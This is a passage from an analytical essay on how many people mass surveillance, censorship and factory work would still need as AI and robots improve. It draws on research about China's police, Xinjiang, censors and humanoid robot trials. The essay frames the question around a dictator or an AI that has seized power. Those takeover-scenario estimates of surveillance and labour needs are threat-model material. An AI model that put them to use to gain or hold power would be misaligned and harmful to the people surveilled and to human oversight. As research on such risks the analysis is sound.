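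A dictator or an AI that had seized power wouldn't have to obey such rules. They could also accept more crashes and blocked streets than Waymo can, so they could leave more requests unanswered. But that wouldn't necessarily save labour. Aurora designs its trucks to pull off the road safely if nobody answers a request, and a truck that can't continue by itself will stay there until somebody comes. If answering a request takes 30 seconds and recovering a truck takes two hours, ignoring requests saves work only if fewer than one in 240 leads to a recovery.

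## How many people does mass surveillance need?

A surveillance network also needs repair crews and operators, and before AI most of its labour went into operating it. People have to install and repair the cameras, label examples to train the software, watch the footage, read the messages, decide whom to pursue, and then pursue them. AI now does much of the watching and reading. It has had less effect on decisions about whom to pursue, and almost none on repairing cameras or taking people into custody.

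### Officers and informants

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, did nearly all of this by hand. It employed 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6% of the population, according to Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies China, in The Diplomat (2024). Historians usually estimate that it also had about 180,000 unofficial informants, a little over 1% of the population.

At the Stasi's ratio of officers to population, China would have 8.4 million secret police. Pei thinks its domestic security agency probably has about 100,000, alongside some 2 million uniformed police. But WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024), a radio interview with Pei, cites estimates of up to 16 million informants, from university students to taxi drivers. That is about 1.1% of the population, almost the same share as in East Germany.

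Part of the gap of eight million secret police comes from counting different people, so technology can't account for all of it. The Stasi's total included foreign spies and a guards regiment, while in China ordinary police do much of the political work. Informants are also hard to compare with staff. If the 16 million each spent an hour a week informing (an invented figure), they would do the work of about 480,000 full-time employees, and many may do far less than that.

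Pei (2023) argues in *The Sentinel State* that Chinese surveillance is above all labour-intensive, despite its reputation for advanced technology. In Cheung's (2024) summary, the system depends less on facial recognition and GPS tracking than on the people a Leninist party can organise. These people save effort by concentrating on priority individuals and places instead of watching everyone equally.

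Pei argues in China Leadership Monitor that another government could buy China's surveillance equipment but would still lack an organization like the Chinese Communist Party. High-tech surveillance is best at detecting what people do in public, and a regime with less control over daily life would struggle to recruit a vast network of mostly volunteer informants. If Pei is right, a small group that seized a country without such a party could cover it with cameras and still know much less about its people than the Chinese government knows about its own.

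### Xinjiang's assistant police

In Xinjiang, the region in China's far west where most Uyghurs live, the state added cameras, checkpoints and people at the same time. After deadly riots in the regional capital in 2009, it recruited nearly 90,000 new police officers and raised the public security budget by 356%, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019), a study of official recruitment documents, describes the result as a police force with several tiers.

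Most of the later jobs were in the bottom tier. An article by the same two researchers for the Jamestown Foundation reports that 95% of the advertised posts were for assistant police, to staff about 7,500 "convenience police stations". *Securitizing Xinjiang* adds that these posts offered high salaries despite low educational requirements, perhaps because the region needed so many people so quickly.

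Each station had a quota of 6 to 30 staff, and the advertised jobs averaged about 12 assistants per station. Staffing one post around the clock takes five people, so a station with 12 assistants can keep only two or three of them on duty at a time. Across all the stations, about 18,000 of 90,000 assistants would be on the street at any moment.

The cameras evidently didn't remove the need for these people, because a camera can recognise someone at a checkpoint but can't search a bag or lead anyone away. Still, Xinjiang is weak evidence on whether technology saves labour, because the state wanted far more surveillance than before. The same amount of checking without cameras might have taken several times as many police.

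### Did facial recognition replace police?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides a better test. It searches almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identifies about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. It then matches these with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news reports recorded between 2014 and 2020.

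Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest, so the places with the most of it would often be the places with the most protests, and a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest and which the police can't choose. They used a statistical procedure to select, from 18 measurements such as rain, thunder and wind speed, the combinations that best predicted unrest in a given place, taking account of whether people were also protesting elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures (the administrative level below a province) that had already bought more facial recognition.

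In a prefecture whose past purchases of surveillance AI were one standard deviation above the average, the effect of protest-friendly weather was about a quarter smaller. A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, as one would expect if nobody had time to look at the footage. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no difference either, so the finding doesn't seem to be explained by well-run local governments buying more new technology in general.

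The evidence is limited because the purchases, unlike the weather, aren't random. The result for facial recognition also misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in two of the four main versions of the test. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

The researchers also found that police departments hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought the technology. Of those hired, a larger share worked at desks and a smaller share on patrol. The researchers think the software replaces some patrol officers but creates work for skilled people, who analyse its results. Budgets may also explain part of the drop, because money spent on software isn't available to pay recruits.

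A fall in hiring shrinks a police force only slowly. The prefectures in the study each hired an average of 59 police a year. If all 344 prefectures did so, they would hire about 20,000 a year, or 1% of China's 2 million police. Halving that hiring would leave the force smaller by half a per cent a year. The contracts in the study end in 2019, so it doesn't cover the language models that came later.

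### Watching 290,000 cameras

*The party's AI*, a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), describes the "City Brain", a control centre in Pudong, a district of Shanghai with more than 5 million people. Press reports in 2021 said it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. If they all run continuously, they produce nearly 7 million hours of video a day, or 2.5 billion a year.

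Watching all the footage with one person per screen, each working 1,736 hours a year, would take almost 1.5 million people, about a quarter of the district's population. Even on the generous assumption that each person could follow 16 screens at once, it would take about 91,000. No police force would hire that many, so without AI most of the footage would go unseen unless detectives went back to it after a crime. The software therefore mostly does work that nobody did before, rather than replacing 91,000 workers.

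Once software does the watching, people only have to check its alerts. Leaving aside the genuine ones, the number of people needed is

checkers = cameras × false alarms per camera per year × hours per check / H

where H is again the hours one person works in a year. The table assumes that each check takes one minute. The false-alarm rates are assumptions too.

| False alarms per camera | Alerts a day | Checkers needed |
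|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 7 million | 24,000 |
| One a day | 290,000 | 1,000 |
| One a week | 41,000 | 145 |

Even the least efficient of these systems needs about a quarter as many people as it would if each person watched 16 screens, and the most efficient needs fewer people than live in a village. The range is so wide that the number of cameras is a poor predictor of the number of staff.

Face matching produces false alarms in another way, because the software compares every passer-by with everyone on a watchlist. Suppose 10,000 of the cameras can capture faces well, and each sees 5,000 faces a day. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, the system makes 500 billion comparisons a day. If it wrongly declares a match once in a million comparisons, it raises 500,000 false alarms a day, enough to occupy about 1,750 checkers. A watchlist of 100,000 people would require ten times as many checkers.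 The police could reduce false alarms by requiring closer matches, but then they would miss more of the people they were looking for.

Sending officers to every alert without first checking the picture would take far more people than the checking does. If each camera raised one false alarm a day and two officers spent an hour on each, the work would take about 122,000 full-time police, compared with 1,000 people to check the pictures. A ruler could ignore most of the alerts, but then there would be little point in raising them.

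A vision model that can describe a scene might make the first check itself. Baidu, the Chinese search company, already sells a censorship product that uses large models to review borderline images. If a similar model could discard nine in ten of Pudong's false alarms, the number of checkers needed would fall from 1,000 to 100, though the model would presumably discard some real alarms too.

Officials want this kind of saving. A 2023 procurement document for one town in Pudong specified software that could spot illegal parking and street vendors and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. The document said the software would "completely overturn the previous model of manual monitoring". In 2025 many local police bureaus announced they had adopted DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for jobs such as analysing data and dispatching officers. One county in Gansu province said its system could analyse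 suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles. Ryan and colleagues, who did not test these claims, warn that both the officials and the companies have reasons to exaggerate.

### The censors who remain

In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A user of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about it containing the Chinese word for immortality, but the message never arrived. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that another user tried the same word and that message disappeared too.

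China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, too many for human censors to monitor alone. If each user wrote ten messages or posts a day, and a censor needed five seconds to read each one, reading them all would take about 3 million people. If software passed only one in a thousand to a censor, about 3,000 people would be enough.

The real number must be much larger. More than 3,000 staffing companies were recruiting and supplying censors in 2025, according to Open Technology Fund research that Ryan and colleagues cite. The number is probably so high partly because Chinese law makes every platform responsible for policing its own users, so thousands of companies each need reviewers and duplicate much of each other's work. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance now sell their censorship software to smaller firms, which removes some of the duplication. A government that wanted fewer censors could go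 further and run one service for all platforms.

Ryan and colleagues also examined more than 100 advertisements for online censors. Most of the jobs are entry-level, and the most common pay is 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Applicants need little more than a bachelor's degree, basic computer skills and an ability to follow detailed guidelines, but employers also ask for "political acumen" and a feel for the news. Software deletes the obvious violations within seconds, while people deal with satire, coded language and the party's shifting view of what is sensitive. They also review material in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which commercial models handle poorly.

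Law thinks mass surveillance will continue to require people, because censorship leaves the software with fewer clear examples of dissent to learn from. People who fear punishment say less or invent puns and euphemisms. Posts from foreign platforms are a poor substitute, since people write differently there. During the 2022 protests against China's Covid-19 restrictions, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a filter to detect.

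Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, offers this as a hopeful sign for dissidents, but the argument may be getting weaker. It applies best to classifiers that learn from thousands of labelled posts. A large language model is trained on broad text that covers puns, history and politics, so it may recognise a new euphemism after one explanation. Censors are also helping to improve the software, as their job advertisements often list reporting its mistakes and new slang to the engineers as a duty. Ryan and colleagues expect future advances to reduce the remaining need for human reviewers.

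Language models could eventually weaken Pei's argument as well. Informants are useful largely because they hear what people say in private, and software that scans private chats now collects some of this. People who know their chats are scanned can complain in person instead, such as on a walk in the park, where the state would still need an informant or a hidden microphone.

It is unclear whether any of this has made repression cheaper overall. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. He doesn't know whether AI has reduced that spending since.

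### Labelling pictures and fixing cameras

Camera software also needs people to label examples. Flock, an American company, sells licence plate cameras that are used in thousands of US communities. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* describes training materials that Flock accidentally exposed. They showed that the company hired workers in the Philippines through Upwork, a freelancing site, to review and classify footage, including footage of people and vehicles in the United States. Futurism reports that the tasks included sorting vehicles by colour, make and model, transcribing licence plates and labelling audio clips.

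Labelling examples to train surveillance software is very different from watching the cameras. At 20 seconds per picture, labelling a million pictures takes about 5,600 hours, or a little over three people for a year, and the resulting software can run on any number of cameras. The number of labellers therefore depends little on the number of cameras, just as a chip plant needs most of its staff even when it makes very little. More labelling is needed when something changes, such as the design of licence plates. Labellers also don't need to be loyal to the government that will use the software; Flock's lived in another country.

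The work of installing and repairing cameras grows with their number. The security agencies in the *AI-tocracy* data bought an average of 2,118 cameras per prefecture per quarter, which would be about 2.9 million a year nationwide. If two people need three hours to mount and connect each camera, installation would occupy about 10,000 workers.

Maintaining the existing cameras takes more people, though nobody seems to know how many cameras China has. In 2017 a state magazine reported that Skynet, the national network, had 20 million, while one later report gives 600 million. If each camera lasts ten years, takes six hours of work to replace and needs an hour of cleaning or repair a year, 20 million cameras would require about 18,000 workers. 600 million would require about 550,000, more than five times Pei's estimate for the whole domestic security agency.

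AI has taken over very little of this work. Software can detect when a camera's picture goes dark or blurry, which reduces inspection rounds, but someone still has to climb up and fix the camera. The jobs are also spread over streets across the country, so travel adds to the hours.

Drones can replace some fixed cameras. Police in the city of Jiujiang reported in 2024 that they had deployed more than 560 drones, covering 4,200 square kilometres. Drones need no poles or cables, but they do need mechanics and, unless they fly themselves, crews. Phones save far more labour. The people being watched buy, charge and replace their own phones, so a state that tracks phones and reads messages doesn't have to install or maintain most of its sensors itself.

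### Decisions and arrests

Computers could already make many of the decisions, so how many people make them depends largely on what the ruler wants. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI would play only a supporting role and never make rulings. But in Anhui province, a system for common cases such as theft and traffic accidents has reportedly cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50–70%, which would let one prosecutor review two to three times as many cases.

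Shanghai still uses human prosecutors, but its rules encourage them to agree with the software. If it recommends prosecution or prison and a prosecutor prefers something milder, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form for a superior. Police in Xinjiang were ordered to follow a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform without question, even though early versions wrongly classified some people as high-risk. Officials who must always agree with the software add no judgement of their own, so a ruler willing to accept its errors could do without them.

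Enforcing a decision can take no labour when the penalty is electronic. Chinese platforms automatically suspend accounts and limit who sees a post, and the Pudong town's plans may include automatic fines for illegal parking. These penalties work on people who need their account or have money to lose, but someone eventually has to visit a person who ignores a fine.

Good identification saves the most work on visits. In 2020, a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. After the blank-paper protests, police visited the homes of demonstrators who had covered their faces and never dealt with an officer, and warned them not to protest again. If China's police gave such a warning to one person in a thousand every year, and each visit took two officers four hours including travel, they would need about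 6,500 officers.

That calculation assumes the visits are spread evenly over the year and nobody resists. If 100,000 people fill a square one evening, the police need enough officers nearby that night who are willing to act, even if they can identify everyone there. Facial recognition helps more beforehand, by deterring people from coming, and afterwards, when the police can visit participants one at a time.

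Detention takes far more people than warnings do. If a state held a million prisoners with one guard on duty for every 50, it would need about 100,000 guards to cover all hours. Chinese prisons are trying to automate part of this work. State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in 2023, and some track inmates' locations continuously or take roll call by facial recognition. If automation let one guard handle 200 prisoners, the state would need about 25,000 guards. They would still have to open doors, break up fights and take sick prisoners to a doctor.

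## Can general-purpose robots do the work that people still do?

A prison guard's job involves too many different tasks for any single-purpose machine, and much of the other work that people still do is just as varied. People thread cables into drones, clear jams on the circuit-board line, climb up to broken cameras and drive out to stuck cars. Few of these tasks take enough hours in one place to justify the cost of a specialized machine. A general-purpose robot, meant to do many physical tasks without a redesign for each, could do them in turn. Most of the companies in this section give their robots a roughly human shape so that the robots can use doors, stairs and tools made for people.

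### What the jobs demand

Threading a cable takes fingers that can hold something soft without crushing it. It also takes a sense of touch, because the worker's hand often hides the socket, and the only sign of success may be a faint click.

Clearing a jam mostly takes judgement. Pulling out a bent part can be easy, but somebody first has to work out why it stuck and whether the machine is safe to restart.

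Repairs in awkward places also require strength and balance. A technician may have to kneel under a conveyor and hold up a cover with one hand while undoing a bolt with the other.

Battery life matters more at scattered sites than in a factory. A factory robot can charge beside the production line, but one that services a row of pylons has to carry enough energy to get there, work and come back. It also has to handle unexpected problems, since the nearest person may be hours away.

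### Brains or bodies?

In their interview, Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the control software, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful, and factories are building more of them every month.

Binder also thinks hardware isn't the bottleneck. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no touch sensors. The hooks are weaker evidence than the remote-controlled arms, because many users still have one working hand and can feel some of the hook's grip through the cable.

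Lee thinks the robots' bodies are inadequate too. Human hands are full of sensors that help them apply exactly the right force to pick something up without crushing it. He adds that a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

But Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the machines around them, perhaps with bigger knobs. Designers can also remove a difficult task. In *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the American company Figure reports that the forearm was the part of its robot that failed most often in the car factory. The next model has no moving cables in the wrist electronics, so no person or robot has to fit them.

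### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, made the most detailed case against today's humanoids in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). He criticised Figure and Tesla's announced plan to teach robots manual skills from videos of people using their hands. The companies hoped to repeat the success of language models, which learned from huge amounts of text.

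Brooks argues that earlier successes of this kind relied on careful preparation of the data. In speech recognition, for example, engineers first cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods from telephone research into which parts of speech a listener needs. Nobody has done similar work for touch. There is no established way to record, store and play back touch, so a video of a hand leaves out much of what the person is responding to.

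A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

The experiment supports Lee less than it seems, because the woman did light the match. If losing touch only made robots four times slower, a builder could use four times as many. But the woman could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, and she had learned the skill with her sense of touch intact. Brooks also doubts that robots trained on video alone will learn such tasks at all, and says that speed isn't his point.

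One of Brooks's readers replied that software can learn a task from different inputs than people use, such as infrared, ultrasound or electrical sensors. Self-driving cars, similarly, use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes. Brooks answered that he objected only to relying on ordinary cameras, not to any of those solutions. His objection is therefore narrower than his title suggests, and companies can meet it by adding sensors.

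Figure has since done so, and its *Introducing Helix 02* describes control software that uses touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms. According to VnExpress' *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, the company says its robot has unscrewed bottle caps, dispensed exact amounts from a syringe and taken pills out of an organiser when it couldn't see them clearly. Brooks had written that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. If Figure's claims hold up, he was right that robots need touch but may have been too pessimistic about how soon they would have enough of it. His own company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

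Brooks's other objection is about safety. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its mass by eight, and he estimates that its motors must use at least eight times as much energy to keep it upright. That energy can injure anyone nearby if the robot falls, so he advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. A factory with no people in it would avoid these injuries, though falling robots could still damage equipment. But people and robots would share the floor for most of the time it takes to automate a factory.

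### Humanoids at work

The figures in this table come from robot makers, their customers or their staff.

| Robot | Task | Speed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | loading sheet metal | about 72 parts an hour | over 99% was the target |
| Kuavo at ZhaoFeng | loading machine parts | 35–40 seconds a cycle (skilled worker: 15) | over 98% |
| Walker S2 | stacking boxes, quality control | 30–50% of a person's productivity | not given |
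| Galbot's pharmacy robot | fetching medicines | about a minute per product | over 95% |

Figure's robot worked at BMW's plant in South Carolina for 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. At three parts per cycle, it averaged about one cycle every 150 seconds, while BMW required one every 84 seconds. The robot may have spent the extra time waiting for the line, so this doesn't prove that it was slow. Figure aimed for zero human interventions per shift, but it published neither the number of interventions nor the success rate. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that BMW also had to add safety barriers and improve the plant's 5G coverage. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* points out that the robot did the same task throughout, while the people around it switched between tasks and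 handled the exceptions.

ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, has used about a dozen of Leju Robotics' Kuavo humanoids for a year. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that they ran for around 1,000 hours and loaded more than 60,000 parts. That is about one part a minute, which fits the cycle time of a single robot, so the 1,000 hours must be the total for all of them, and each worked for only about 80 hours in the year. A skilled worker taking 15 seconds per part could have loaded that many in 250 hours, or about six weeks.

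UBTech's brand officer, Michael Tam, gave the Walker S2 figures in The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). A slow robot could make up for its speed by working without breaks. UBTech suggests that 80% of a person's efficiency could be enough for a factory, according to TechSpot's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. If only hours mattered, even 40% would be enough, because a robot working 5,000 hours a year at that speed would do 2,000 hours of a person's work. But neither the BMW robot nor the ZhaoFeng robots came close to 5,000 hours.

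The success rate affects the size of the workforce more than speed does. At 98%, a Kuavo fails once in 50 cycles, or about every half hour. If each failure takes a person one minute to fix, one person could look after about 30 robots, by the fan-out formula from the section on running a fleet. At their present speed, those robots would do the work of 12 people. If the robots worked as fast as a skilled worker, each would fail about every 12 minutes. One person could then look after only 13 of them, which would do the work of 13 people. The factory would spend less on hardware because it would need fewer robots for the same work, but it would need almost as many people to look after them.

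At 99.8% and the present speed, by contrast, the same person could look after more than 300 robots doing the work of over 120 people. In practice, the labour saving would be smaller, because the robots would spend some time waiting for help and would need repairs.

### A person inside the robot

Remote control is one way to test Cotra's and Lee's explanations. If a person steers the robot and it still fails, poor control software can't be the reason.

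A Reuters investigation, reprinted by SigmaLive as *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*, describes a training centre in Liuzhou where people use headsets and handheld controllers to guide humanoids through tasks such as sorting crates and making coffee. Even with a person guiding the robot, most attempts fail. A novice might get one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced trainer one in 50.

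That seems to support Lee. But the trainers presumably can't feel what the robot touches, and a movement may have to be unusually clean to be usable as training data. Experienced trainers are also six times as successful with the same robot bodies, which shows how much depends on control. Binder's surgical robots succeed with a person in control, but they are expensive, perform a narrow set of tasks and have highly trained operators.

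Many people in the industry agree with Cotra. Half a dozen executives and researchers told Reuters that Chinese humanoids have excellent hardware but lack the intelligence for general work. A robot may do a task correctly at one workstation and fail when the lighting, angle or object changes. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes robot control software, also calls adapting to such changes a bigger challenge than dexterity.

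### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested its control software in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. It had robots try to pick up toys, fold towels and make beds. Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that they completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Robots with the same hardware and task-specific training, but without earlier training on videos of people, completed about 9% of theirs.

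Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) says the robot had to finish the whole task within a time limit, and that any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. The toy task involved 13 to 15 toys. If the robot succeeded at the average rate, and each toy was a separate chance to fail, it handled about 96% of the toys correctly. At the same rate per step, a 50-step repair would succeed only 13% of the time unless the robot noticed and corrected its mistakes.

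The rise from 9% to 56% is good evidence for Cotra's view, because only the software changed. But the tasks hardly test what Lee and Brooks doubt robots can do. A year earlier, Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, had explained that robots can fold towels because the job needs no sense of touch, little force and precision of only one to three centimetres. Fitting a connector may need precision of a millimetre or less. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* also notes that the results are the company's own and that nobody has independently reviewed them.

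So better software can probably make today's robot bodies useful for carrying, sorting and tidying. The evidence on cable work and repairs is closer to Lee's view. The City News Service article predicts that humanoids will need at least eight more years before they can assemble wiring harnesses in car factories.

### Who buys humanoids?

Companies shipped about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, and Chinese manufacturers made 95% of them, according to BofA Global Research figures that Reuters cites. A Chinese official expects the country to build more than 100,000 in 2026, while the City News Service article includes a forecast of 62,500 shipments in China. By comparison, factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025, and five million were in use.

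Shipments are a poor measure of how much work humanoids do. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that most of the machines are still in labs and showrooms. Chinese governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. Many of the robots go to training centres for robots. Three of these centres brought UBTech about $80 million in sales, according to eWeek's *China Opens ‘Robot Schools’ to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks*.

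Private orders are smaller and more cautious. GXO, an American logistics company, plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

### The people who train the robots

Every robot that works by itself relies on the earlier labour of people who showed it, or its software, what to do. Some trainers steer robots by remote control, as in Liuzhou, where Reuters saw about a dozen at work. Others wear cameras while they do ordinary tasks. Tesla gave workers helmets and backpacks with five cameras to record jobs such as folding a T-shirt.

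Nobody seems to have counted these trainers. In June 2026 the Chinese government told ten provinces to find at least 20 training sites each. If 200 sites each had a dozen trainers on duty, they would employ 2,400 people at a time. BCCCI quotes a trainer at one of Leju's centres as saying the job needs little education.

The number of people needed to produce robot training data could grow a lot. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told Reuters that the industry has about 500,000 hours of good training data and needs 100 million. If each hour of data took an hour of remote control, collecting the rest would take about 57,000 people working full-time for a year. If only one attempt in 50 were usable, it would take nearly 3 million people. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, pointed to the "inherent slowness" of making data by hand.

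Filming people is much faster. Figure says more than 86,000 people a week record their everyday activities for it with a phone app or wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. That comes to about 50,000 hours a day, or four hours a week per person. At this rate, Figure would collect 100 million hours in about five and a half years. The filming takes as many hours as about 10,600 full-time jobs, but much of it may be of chores people would do anyway. The videos don't record what the hands feel, which is the drawback Brooks described.

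Each new task already seems to need less training. According to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), Figure's latest software used half as much task-specific data as its predecessor and performed as well in the 30 unfamiliar homes as the predecessor had in one familiar place. Total training may still rise for a while, because companies keep adding tasks. At ZhaoFeng, the robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily.

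Training robots, like labelling pictures for surveillance cameras, takes the same labour however many machines later run the software. Remote help, however, takes more labour as the number of robots grows. 1X, which is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, lets owners book a remote expert to supervise the robot during unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

Demonstrations of rare skills may be harder to collect than demonstrations of common ones. Millions of people can show how to fold a towel, but only a few can repair a particular chip-making machine. Those few would have to agree to wear the cameras, and the recordings might not show why they did each step.

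### A cheaper machine and one person

Lee expects specialised robots with a human helper to beat humanoids at most jobs for a long time. A simple arm bolted to the floor can do 90% of a task if someone sets the box of parts beside it. The arm also costs less, lasts longer and is easier to repair than a robot that can fetch the box.

Manufacturers mostly agree with him so far. The carmaker Geely tested UBTech's humanoids at its Ningbo plant, but told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles still "handle all key tasks on the active assembly line". A fixed arm can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, while a Kuavo humanoid takes 35 to 40.

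Conventional robot arms lose much of their advantage when the work keeps changing, because retooling is expensive. Many small manufacturers that often switch products still load parts by hand. Conventional arms also handle soft packages poorly. In older factories, rebuilding the hall to suit conventional robots often costs more than the robots themselves.

Humanoids could also save more labour where the leftover work is scattered. If a machine does 95% of a job and a person does the rest, 20 such machines in one hall leave enough work for one full-time worker, and replacing that worker with a humanoid would save only one wage. If the machines were at 20 remote sites, each site would need somebody nearby for three minutes of work an hour, so 20 humanoids could replace up to 20 people on every shift. At the Kuavo's average 2025 price of about $46,000, the humanoids would cost about $920,000.

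Being slow would hardly matter at a remote site. A robot working at a fifth of a person's speed would need 15 minutes of each hour to do what a person does in three. But it would have to handle whatever came up, because every failure could mean a long trip for a technician. If each site had ten such jobs a day and the robot succeeded at 95% of them, a technician would have to visit every other day on average. Current humanoids are reliable at one practised task and much less reliable in new situations, so they suit the hall better than the remote site.

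China's State Grid, which runs most of the country's power network, plans to try robots on scattered work anyway. In April 2026 it announced it would spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs to inspect substations and maintain the grid. State media said each machine would save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour costs. If a worker costs $20,000 a year, each machine would have to replace four to six people. That may be possible for a robot dog that walks inspection rounds day and night, but it seems very unlikely for a humanoid doing repairs. A worker at the Liuzhou centre said its robots manage simple tasks at only 20% of a person's speed or output.

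## How small and how unskilled could the remaining workforce be?

If robots keep struggling with cables, jams and remote repairs, a builder could use AI-directed labour, giving that work to beginners with cameras and earpieces. When a drone won't start, for example, a trained technician might guess from experience that a solder joint has cracked. A beginner would hold the drone up to the camera, touch two probes to the points the AI names and read out the number on the meter. The AI would diagnose the cracked joint and the beginner would reheat it, though soldering still takes practice.

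On the simplest airframe work at Alabuga, three specialists supervised eight trainees. An AI that could supervise as well as the specialists would only cut the team from 11 people to eight, but it would replace the people who were hard to hire.

### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. They multiply three gains. Workers would become about twice as productive, because AI would bring them up to the level of today's best workers. Better planning would make firms about three times as productive. And about twice as many people would do manual work, because AI would have taken over office jobs. The product is 12, which they round to 10. They call the note rough, though in a later summary, *The industrial explosion*, they write that the increase could come within a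 few years.

The extra manual workers don't help anyone who wants a small workforce, but the other two gains would multiply output per worker by six. A factory that needs 600 people today would then need 100 to produce the same amount.

The gain per worker depends on how much output varies among people in the same job. *AI's most important number has never been measured* cites an analysis by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch that drew on 68 studies of actual work output. The analysis expressed the spread as a standard deviation, in per cent of average output. On a bell curve, about one worker in six is at least one standard deviation above average, and about one in 700 is at least three above. The last two columns show how much output would rise if an AI raised the average to those levels.

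| Complexity of the work | Standard deviation | Average raised by one | Average raised by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Medium | 32% | 1.3 times | 2.0 times |
| High | 48% | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |

Davidson and Hadshar get their doubling by assuming that AI can bring everyone up to three standard deviations above the average, which is the level of the best worker in 700. For simple assembly, the same assumption gives a gain of nearly 60%. Some of that worker's advantage is probably strength, quick fingers or enthusiasm, which instructions through an earpiece can't supply. The possible gain is larger if the very best workers are further ahead than a bell curve implies. There may be no gain on a line where a machine sets the pace.

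The gain for firms compares average firms with very good ones, and the difference ranges from 1.7 to 3.7 times in the studies behind it. Good firms tend to have better machines, which advice can't replace, and partly for this reason Davidson and Hadshar chose a less extreme comparison for firms. But good firms probably also hire better workers, in which case multiplying the two gains counts part of that advantage twice. With gains of 1.5 times for workers and 1.7 times for firms, output per worker would be about two and a half times as high, and the factory of 600 would need about 235 people.

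### Novices in a laboratory

The largest experiment on AI help with unfamiliar manual work took place in a biology laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to complete a set of tasks. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, and the rest to use the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

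So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The true success rate with AI could be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to more than two and a half times that rate. There were some signs of a benefit, as the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though that estimate is also compatible with no effect.

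Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. For manual work, watching somebody do it may be better than reading a description. Two in five people in the AI group never showed the AI a picture of their work.

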